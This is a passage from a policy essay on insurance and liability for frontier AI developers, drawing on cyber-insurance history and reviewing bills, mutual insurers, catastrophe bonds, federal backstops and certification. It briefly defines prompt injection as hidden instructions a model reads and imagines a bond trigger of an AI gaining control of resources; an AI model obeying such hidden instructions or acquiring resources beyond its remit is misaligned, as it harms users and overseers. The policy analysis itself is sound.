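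These accounts come mostly from insurers, brokers and lawyers, who have reasons to describe underwriting as strict. None includes data on how often insurers waived a requirement to win a customer. Maria Long is the chief underwriting officer of Resilience, a managing general agent that also sells security services. She told Snape in 2025 that she did not see controls getting worse, but warned that pressure to win business can lead some insurers to loosen their standards. The evidence on policy terms is also mixed. Long saw broader cover, while TechTarget reported higher deductibles and more exclusions.

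Insurers can also keep a security requirement but enforce it only after an attack. About three-quarters of the roughly 38,500 cyber claims that American insurers closed in 2024 ended without a payment. Insurers attribute many of the unpaid claims to poor security, false answers or late notice, although some losses may have been smaller than the deductible.

Cyber insurers may have kept their requirements because they find out about mistakes fairly quickly. With tens of thousands of claims a year, an insurer that stopped asking for MFA could see the effect on its losses within a year or two. It would also remember the losses of 2020 and 2021. An insurer that stopped asking a frontier developer for test results might not have a large claim for a decade, so cyber insurers' experience is only mildly reassuring about AI.

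### When controls stay the same and attacks improve

Long worried most that companies' defences were not keeping up with attackers who use AI. She said security that was among the best available 18 months earlier might no longer be enough.

Hinton describes a manufacturer that required MFA on every account but let staff use codes sent by text message. The company could have truthfully told an underwriter that it used MFA everywhere. An attacker still intercepted the login details, took over the chief financial officer's account and made fraudulent transfers that cost the company £150,000. Travelers, the insurer that reported the case, also blamed the lack of a separate check on payments.

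Leaving security requirements unchanged while attackers adapt can lead to as many break-ins as relaxing them. Suppose 10,000 insured companies each face one serious account takeover attempt a year, and MFA stops 95% of these attempts. If every company uses MFA, there are 500 break-ins. If insurers let 2,000 companies go without it, all 2,000 suffer a break-in, as do 400 of the others, for a total of 2,400. The same number would occur if every company kept MFA but attackers learned to get past it 24% of the time. Insurers can reverse the first increase by enforcing their old requirement, but they need a new one to reverse the second.

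Competition can make a new requirement hard to introduce. Some kinds of MFA, such as physical keys that work only on the genuine website, resist this attack. But 36% of the 1,132 IT professionals in Kaseya's survey already named MFA as the security measure that causes the most friction, twice as many as named the next one. The first insurer to require a more demanding kind could lose customers to rivals that still accept text-message codes, so standards could fall behind attacks even if no insurer lowers them.

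Some insurers have started to update their requirements, and according to the National Law Review article, they increasingly regard text messages as inadequate for MFA. But in November 2026, *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* (San Jose, 2026) reported that ransomware attackers had changed how they get into companies' systems faster than insurers had changed their forms. Attackers can also trick people instead of breaking through technical defences. This kind of deception accounted for 57% of cyber claims at Resilience in the first half of 2025. MFA does not stop an employee from sending money to someone who uses AI to imitate the boss's voice.

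An AI insurer could make the same mistake by requiring a safety test designed for an earlier generation of models. Every developer might pass it each year while the models gained dangerous abilities that the test did not measure.

### Why Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat this

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that AI insurers will also price by company size and industry, so developers will get little reward for making their models safer. This is partly because insurers lack data. Companies prefer to keep incidents quiet, and past attacks are a poor guide to new ones. Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, and the rules had still not taken effect in October 2025.

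This problem could be worse for frontier AI. Cyber insurers still lack good evidence about which controls work best, and the insurers of a few AI developers would have far fewer claims to learn from.

Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to find it too expensive to assess AI systems properly. This is less convincing for frontier developers than for ordinary businesses. In the worked example, an insurer could spend $10m on testing and use only about 3% of the developer's $300m premium. But the insurer would still have to find qualified testers, and a rival might offer the developer a policy that required fewer tests.

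Cyber and AI insurers also both face the danger that many customers will suffer losses at once. Cyber insurers responded by asking the government for a backstop, limiting how much cover they sold, and excluding some attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, and the AI exclusions of 2026 fit that prediction.

They also think insurers will help customers limit their legal liability without making them safer, as cyber insurers' lawyers sometimes do. Trout accepts this criticism. His remedy is to make incidents harder to hide, and he cites breach notification laws as a successful example. But those laws also led to the lawsuits that made companies want to hide evidence. Reports that go to a government agency and can't be used in court might provide the data without giving companies more reason to hide evidence.

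Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require incident reports, audits and tests instead of relying on liability and insurance. They concede that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. They still expect insurers to cope with some AI risks, such as self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and may be common enough to study.

The claim that cyber insurance does little to improve security seems too strong, given how common multi-factor authentication has become among applicants. But insurers tightened their requirements only after heavy losses, about eight years after the meeting in Washington. Waiting for losses may be tolerable when a typical claim costs one company some money, but it is a poor way to prevent an AI catastrophe.

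### Trout's reply

Trout answers that cyber insurers have priced the risk well overall, even if they can't tell one customer's risk from another's. His main example is 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused $3bn of insured losses worldwide but the American loss ratio was only 32.4%.

This example is weaker than it looks. American cyber premiums were $7.25bn in 2023, according to Business Insurance, and AM Best's data show no fall between 2015 and 2023. Premiums in 2017 therefore can't have been higher than $7.25bn, and a loss ratio of 32.4% means claims were at most about $2.3bn. So at least some of NotPetya's $3bn must have fallen on insurers in other countries or on other kinds of policy. The drug company Merck, for instance, made its $1.4bn claim under property policies.

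Trout treats the losses of 2020 and 2021 as an exception caused by the pandemic, which few people foresaw. He says loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels. But according to Schwarcz and Wolff, ransomware claims began to surge in 2019, before the pandemic. Total American premiums also fell by only 2.3% in 2024 after years of growth, so they remained above their pre-2020 level. Insurers may have recovered largely because they charged more.

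Trout himself concludes that insurers price known dangers well but fail badly with those they have not considered. If he is right, the pandemic is more a warning than an exception, because AI could easily cause losses that no underwriter has thought of.

The overall figures support him in one way, since the soft market has not so far made cyber insurance unprofitable. After several years of falling prices, the loss ratio is 53%, still within the 40% to 60% he gives as the usual target. He adds that insurers achieved these results partly by excluding or limiting cover for catastrophes.

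The record is much weaker evidence that insurers charge enough for the catastrophes they do cover. Trout cites a 2023 estimate that a cyber disaster expected once in 250 years would cause $30bn in insured American losses, more than four years of American cyber premiums at the 2024 level. If the estimate is right, there was a 96% chance of no such disaster from 2015 to 2025. If such disasters were ten times as likely, the chance would still have been about 64%, so insurers could have badly underestimated the danger and still had the same good results.

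Trout is more persuasive when he argues that insurers can make safety measures a condition of cover even if they can't price them. In the worked example, competition that halves the premium makes the $150m of safety work unprofitable. But the developer would still have to do the work if no insurer would cover the release without it. Like the MFA requirement, this condition works only while every insurer the law accepts insists on it.

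Insurers also need to know which controls to ask for. Trout suggests requiring protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. This is a sensible requirement for AI agents, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model with dangerous abilities. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make AI safe, apart from broad ideas such as audits and testing.

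Cyber insurance provides little support for Trout's other argument, that even crude premiums discourage reckless expansion, because a policy that costs a few thousand dollars is unlikely to persuade a company to do less business online. The effect could also be small for AI, since a $300m premium would be less than half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

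## Proposals to require insurance of frontier AI developers

Several scholars have proposed laws that would bar AI developers from operating without insurance, but no government appears to have passed one. Such a law would be much harder for a developer to ignore than a premium worth half a percent of its revenue, which it could easily afford. CSIS reviews liability rules in the United States, Europe and China, and *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) reviews the main American bills. Neither mentions a jurisdiction that requires frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Weil, a law professor who supports such a requirement, lists drivers, contractors and nuclear operators as precedents, and would probably have included an AI law if he knew of one.

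### What current laws and bills contain

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. It would require the developer of a frontier model to pay for catastrophic harm even if nobody had been careless. The bill defines harm as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1bn of damage to property.

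The bill doesn't require insurance and mentions it only in its findings, which warn of disasters too large for victims or AI companies' customers to "absorb or insure against". One clause could interfere with an insurance requirement, because it cancels any contract under which someone other than a developer must "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" the developer for liability under the bill. Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), says the clause is meant to stop developers from shifting liability to smaller companies. But a liability insurer also promises to indemnify and defend its customer, and the clause makes no exception for insurers. A state that wanted to require developers to buy insurance would have to change the wording first.

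A second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), avoids this problem because its version of the clause applies only to companies that help develop, distribute or use the model. It doesn't require insurance either, but it makes developers keep test results and incident reports for at least six years after release, and lets courts hold missing records against them. Insurers could use these records, and developers would gain less from following advice to put nothing in writing.

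The table lists other laws and proposals. Its details come from CSIS, Weil, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Schwarcz and Wolff, and PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
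| FRONTIER Act, US House | Introduced in July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers assess the largest developers |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | With members of Congress in November 2026 | Tests, safety plans, outside evaluators and incident reports |
| US Senate proposal | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Developers show that they take reasonable precautions |
| California SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | Developers report risks and safeguards |
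| Illinois SB 3444 | In committee in spring 2026 | Shields developers from some liability for disasters |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Signed in June 2026 | Voluntary certification that counts as evidence in court |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have set rules for compensating victims |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Adopted in 2024 | Treats software and AI as products |

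None of these sources describes any of the texts as requiring insurance. Weil writes that the FRONTIER Act would have to be amended to connect it to insurance. China's government promotes AI insurance more actively than most governments, but CSIS describes the Chinese guidelines of March 2026 as a way to speed up the use of AI and does not mention compulsory cover for developers.

The Illinois bill would undermine an insurance requirement. It would protect a developer from liability for certain disasters if the developer met conditions that include not having caused them intentionally or recklessly. Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes, so even a $30bn policy could pay victims nothing if the developer had this protection.

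### A broad mandate or a narrow one

Trout compares two ways to write an insurance requirement:

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Against what | Many kinds of harm, with catastrophes often excluded | Named catastrophes that the insurer can't exclude |
| For how much | About $100m | About $2bn or more |
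| From whom | Almost any insurer, including a captive | A highly rated insurer, but not a captive that covers only its parent |
| Likely result | Several insurers compete | One mutual or joint underwriting association |

He expects the broad version to achieve little. Insurers would probably be willing to sell the cover, but they would spread their attention over many small customers and wait to learn the risk from claims. They might also sell below cost to collect claims data before their rivals did. The largest developers would avoid outside scrutiny by using captives.

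A soft market would make this worse. Trout warns of a race to the bottom if the law accepts insurers with poor financial ratings, although he doubts the effect would be large, because weak insurers may avoid such an unfamiliar risk. But the American insurers that failed in the 1980s sought out risky business, which is a reason to worry more than he does.

The narrow version names the dangers a policy must cover, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects no one to sell cover much above $500m. He doesn't want a lack of cover to stop AI development, so he suggests that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers form a joint underwriting association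 if the developers don't.

He prefers a mutual because it would return surplus premiums to its members and could borrow their engineers, who understand the models better than insurers do. A joint association would cost developers more and probably do less to prevent accidents. It could also lose the power to refuse a dangerous developer if the law required it to cover everyone. The law would have to distinguish between insurers that lack the money to cover a model and those that think the model is unsafe.

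Trout expects either body to have a monopoly, which would protect it from price wars, but only because nobody else wanted to sell so much cover. He notes that some airlines and nuclear operators already have policies in the low billions of dollars. If enough capital flowed into insurance, a group of highly rated insurers might offer a developer $2bn of cover with fewer tests than the mutual required. The law could prevent this by accepting only the mutual's or the association's policies.

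### Whether a mutual would be strict with its owners

A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have to inspect its own owners. The New England mill owners who formed mutuals had good reason to want premiums that matched the risk, because they had to cover any shortfall themselves. But if a developers' mutual capped each policy at $2bn, outsiders might bear most of the losses from a larger disaster. All its members could therefore gain from lenient inspections and low premiums.

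Trout thinks that requiring a high financial rating would help the mutual resist pressure to underprice. The rating would be good evidence that the mutual could pay a claim, but weaker evidence that it tested models properly. For example, five members might satisfy a rating agency by funding a $2bn payout with $400m each, without examining a model. A company with Anthropic's revenue takes in $400m in about two days.

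The members would also be competitors, so if one asked for a lenient inspection, the other four would have reason to object. They would share the cost of an accident and lose business to a company that got through inspection faster. But they would have much less reason to object to a standard that was too lenient for all five.

### Smaller developers

Smaller developers might be unable to afford so much cover. By Trout's figures, Cohere's annualised revenue in 2025 was about $100m, and a $2bn policy with a premium of 10% of the limit would cost twice that. Trout's narrow mandate would leave out companies that are not at the frontier. He suggests that if lawmakers include smaller companies, the required cover should rise with a developer's activity.

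This is fair to small companies, but a model's danger depends on what it can do as well as how much its developer sells. A start-up could train a dangerous model before it had any customers. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill partly deals with this. According to Baker Botts, it covers companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. A developer with no revenue could still meet the second test. But a company with little revenue that built a dangerous model cheaply would meet neither, so a safety agency would need some way to add it.

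### How much a premium would matter

At Trout's prices of 6% to 10% of the limit, $300m of cover would cost $18m to $30m a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $183m a day, so at that rate it would take in $30m in less than four hours. Even waiving the whole premium would therefore hardly affect its decisions.

A $2bn policy at a 10% premium would cost $200m, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. The discount for safety could be much smaller than that. In the worked example, the release has a 1% chance of causing far more than $2bn of harm, so the expected payout is $20m and the other $180m of the premium pays for uncertainty, capital and expenses. Halving the chance of disaster would justify a discount of only $10m. The developer would also save $50m on its own expected loss, but the total of $60m is far less than the $150m cost of the safety work.

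If the insurer halved the whole $200m premium instead, the developer would save $150m in total and just break even. The insurer might do this if the safety work also made the model much easier to understand. But a developer in a race also has to consider the revenue it would lose through delay. A new model that raised Anthropic's revenue by a tenth would bring in about $18m a day, so delaying it by one day could lose the company more than the $10m discount would save.

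Refusing cover would matter far more, because keeping the same model off the market for a month would cost the developer about $550m in revenue. An insurer could therefore get a developer to fix a problem by making the fix a condition of cover.

In a soft market, a price cut would weaken an already small incentive, but a second insurer willing to cover the release without the fix would remove the main one. Lawmakers who rely on an insurance requirement should therefore worry more about who may sell the cover, and on what conditions, than about the exact premium.

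### Weil's plan for harm that insurers can pay for

Weil would require developers to insure the part of their liability that private capital could realistically cover. The government would set minimum coverage for different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers would assess the models and put safety rules in their policies. Weil doesn't think the government would need AI expertise to do its part.

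Weil would let insurers compete, arguing that they would lose money on claims if they charged too little and lose customers if they charged too much. But an insurer that charges too much loses the customer at the next renewal, while one that charges too little might not face a large claim for ten years. Competition may well produce reasonable prices for frequent harms, such as chatbots giving costly wrong answers, but for rare disasters it would put insurers under the same pressure that led American liability insurers to underprice in the early 1980s.

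Weil recognises that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer can't lose more than it has. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. This could help in a soft market. If an insurer charged $150m when its published estimate implied a premium of $300m, a regulator could see the gap without testing the model. But the insurer could hide the gap by lowering its estimate, and it would be hard to prove that an estimate of a very rare event was false.

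He also expects insurers to charge more when they can't tell how dangerous a model is, so a developer could lower its premium by giving testers better access. This is a good answer to the worry that much of the premium would be a charge for uncertainty, since better access could reduce that charge even if it did not immediately reduce the danger. But an insurer that badly wanted the business could drop the charge immediately, with no claims record to show that this was a mistake.

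Weil says the system would be working as intended if a developer had to slow down because it couldn't afford the premium. That is reasonable when the price reflects danger, but less so when the price is high because insurers have lost their capital to hurricanes. His plan has no equivalent of Trout's joint association to keep cover available.

### Internal use and open-weight models

An insurance requirement that began on the day of release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's models were still in testing. Weil would avoid this by insuring the developer's operations as a whole instead of each model. A large new training run, or the discovery of abilities that the insurer had not evaluated, would prompt a new assessment. Insurers already do something similar in workers' compensation, where they base an employer's premium on expected payroll and adjust it at the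 end of the year.

The Future of Life Institute's first bill also applies to development and training, so the policy would have liability to cover at those stages. Enforcement would be difficult because an insurer might learn about a training run or a new internal use only if the developer reported it, whereas a product launch is public. Cancelling the policy would also stop the whole company from operating legally, and an insurer or a government might hesitate to do that over one dangerous experiment. The law would need a milder penalty, such as a ban on new training runs until the insurer was satisfied.

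The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it after release, because anyone can copy and change the model once its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are published. Weil would have the insurer reassess a developer before it published weights. Afterwards, the insurer could no longer protect itself by demanding that the developer fix or withdraw the model.

The institute's bill would make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from an open-weight model for five years after its release. Victims could sue up to six years after they discovered the injury, or should have discovered it, so a claim could arrive 11 or more years after the release. Annual policies would be a poor match for such long liability. In a soft market, an insurer could sell a cheap one-year policy and leave the business before most of the danger had passed. The developer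 could then stop paying for cover, since it might earn little from a model it gave away.

A law could require the developer to buy all five years of cover before publishing the weights. Many developers would find this expensive, and some would stop releasing open models. Whether that is good depends on how dangerous the models are. An insurer could give some useful evidence of the danger, but it would have no reason to count the benefits of open models to their users.

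### Harm that no insurer could pay for

No insurer could compensate people for human extinction, and smaller catastrophes could also cost more than insurers have. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16tn. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and liability insurers at about $1.1tn, or about 7% of that cost.

Weil and Trout both reply that insurance could still reduce these risks indirectly. Weil argues that the precautions that prevent insurable accidents, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents, would also help prevent the worst ones. This seems right for the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in, but less convincing for a model that causes no harm until it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, because insurers would have no smaller accidents to learn from.

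Weil's other remedy is to punish near misses. When a developer's carelessness caused limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages based on the catastrophe the developer had risked. Suppose poor containment has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a break-in that costs other companies $50m, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10tn disaster. The disaster adds $1bn a year to the expected harm, but the developer could never pay for it. If courts added $10bn to the damages for each break-in, the developer would expect to pay that $1bn a year while it still had assets.

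Punitive damages fill a gap that compensation alone can't, but the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $1bn instead of $10bn. The law would also have to decide whether insurers could pay punitive damages. If they could, an insurer that underpriced the cover would also weaken the penalty; otherwise, a soft market wouldn't affect it.

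An essay in Lawfare proposes that frontier developers jointly pay for any damages beyond what the responsible company could afford. This would give developers a reason to monitor one another. Like the nuclear operators' deferred premiums, the arrangement has no price that insurers could undercut. Trout has suggested that the government could charge developers a premium for disasters that no private insurer would cover. For extinction, this premium would be a tax, since nobody would be left to claim. A soft market would not force the government to lower the premium, because it doesn't compete for customers, but developers could still lobby for a lower one.

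### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also raise cover from investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), an essay in an online magazine, adapts the catastrophe bonds that insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes:

1. Investors pay money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, called a coupon, which works like a premium.
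3. If an event defined in the contract occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
4. If no such event occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

The event that releases the money is called the trigger. It could be a court's award of damages, which is accurate but slow. It could also be something measurable, such as an AI gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. This would release the money faster, but might do so when there was no disaster or fail to when there was one. A third possible trigger is AI losses across the industry passing a threshold, which would spread the cost of one developer's failure over all of them. The essay suggests combining the first two, so that a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court ruling would release it.

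The coupon is the expected yearly loss plus a multiple of that loss to reward investors for the risk:

coupon = L + m × L

Here L is the expected loss as a share of the money invested, and m is the multiple. The essay assumes L is 2% and m is between 4 and 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10m a year, they could support about $350m to $500m of cover. The essay suggests this could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years, partly through governments making the bonds a condition of a licence. Even $5bn would pay for only a twentieth of the disaster in the worked example.

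A bond has a clear advantage over an insurance policy: investors put up the money in advance, so they can't promise more than they have. They also wouldn't need to inspect the developer, because an independent body would score each developer's safety and the coupon would depend on the score. If that body worked for the whole market, investors could not compete for bonds by offering developers an easier test.

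Eager investors could accept a lower return on catastrophe bonds, which would reduce how much a developer saves by making its AI safer. Suppose the coupon on a $500m bond equals the expected annual loss plus m times that loss, and safety work halves the expected loss from 2% to 1%. If m is 5, the coupon falls from 12% to 6% and the developer saves $30m a year. If investors accept an m of 2, the coupon falls from 6% to 3% and the developer saves $15m a year. A developer could also choose a trigger that would hardly ever be met, which would satisfy the law at a low price unless the law specified the trigger.

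Investors might also refuse to buy the bonds. The essay says this would be a sign that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators think. It might be, but the essay also points out that an AI disaster could crash AI shares, so investors would lose money on the bonds just as their other investments fell. They might therefore avoid even bonds that were fairly priced for the chance of a disaster. A law that made the bonds compulsory would have to say whether developers must stop work if the bonds don't sell.

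### CSIS's federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare to pay for the largest AI losses, after developers and insurers have paid their share. It cites a July 2026 report with 37 authors, including people from AIUC, Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The report outlines a scheme in which private insurance would cover about the first $500m, an industry fund would cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would cover losses beyond that. This resembles the scheme for American nuclear power, although CSIS doesn't say that developers should have to buy the private insurance.

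CSIS proposes that the government collect reports of AI incidents and map which losses insurers exclude before it sets the amounts. Congress would also have to define in advance what kind of model failure qualified, how large the total loss had to be, and which official could declare the conditions met. Otherwise courts might spend years deciding whether the government owed anything. Merck's dispute with its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya attack, for example, lasted until January 2024.

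Abraham and another insurance scholar, Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, because existing policies were already paying some claims and a dedicated market would develop. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a free government promise to pay all losses above $20bn can change behaviour before anyone claims on it, because insurers and developers would have no reason to include those losses in their prices. In that respect it would work like a permanent soft market, however disciplined private insurers were.

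CSIS partly recognises this. It reports evidence that the federal terrorism insurance programme acts as a subsidy and has encouraged carelessness, and it wants the industry's own money at stake before the government's. That would help keep developers careful about losses they might have to pay. To do the same for larger losses, the government would have to charge developers for the backstop or set safety conditions of its own.

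### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has proposed a different kind of private oversight, which he likens to bank supervision. The government would license private organisations to certify that developers meet safety standards. In the best-known versions, certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. Weil writes that Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Fathom also paid for the CSIS study, which supports licensing certifiers.

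The legal protection for certified developers varies by state. Connecticut will allow up to five certifiers in a trial that starts in July 2027, and companies will be able to use a certificate as evidence in court. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August 2026, would go further by having courts presume that a certified developer was not liable for the kinds of harm covered by the certificate, unless clear and convincing evidence showed that it had misbehaved intentionally, misled the certifier or hidden a serious risk. California's SB 813 would also protect certified developers. Weil reported in July that it had failed for the session, but CSIS later described it as still moving forward.

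Weil's main objection is that developers would choose and pay their certifiers. A strict certifier would lose customers, and rating agencies were under similar pressure before 2008 to please the banks that paid them to rate mortgage securities. CSIS answers that governments would license the certifiers, and that both state bills bar certifiers' staff from working for the companies they certify or owning shares in them. These rules address one conflict of interest but not the most important one, which is that the certifier would still need the developer's fees next year. Government recognition of ship classification societies did not stop their customers from switching between them before the Erika sank.

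Anthropic's draft bill would allow developers to pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. This would stop a developer from paying more for a good report, but wouldn't by itself stop it from hiring a different evaluator after a bad one. A government agency could prevent that by assigning evaluators and collecting their fees from developers.

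Weil thinks insurers would be stricter than certifiers because they would have to pay for the accidents they failed to prevent. This is an advantage, but developers would choose and pay their insurers too. In a soft market, an insurer that expected no large claim for years could be lenient to keep a customer, much as a certifier could. CSIS suggests using both, with insurers relying on certifiers' reports while risking their own money. That could work if a certificate carried no legal protection. If it made successful lawsuits rarer, the insurer would owe less after an accident and have less reason to check the certifier's work.

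### Whether private oversight would replace public regulation

Trout accepts that successful private regulation could discourage governments from building their own expertise, but argues that private and government regulation can also support each other. He says this is because the threat of government action keeps private regulators strict, and because insurers sometimes develop safety measures that they later ask the government to require, as they did with airbags.

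The threat works only if the government can tell when insurers have become lax. Weil argues that a government able to police certifiers properly would have much less need for them. His own plan faces a similar difficulty in a soft market, because someone must notice when insurers stop asking for tests, and checking their solvency would not reveal this.

Some of the laws and bills would give governments part of this ability. Illinois now requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100m a year and let its director order extra audits after a serious incident or a major change to a model. An agency with those powers could compare the questions insurers had asked a developer with what the agency's own auditors found, before anyone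 made a claim.
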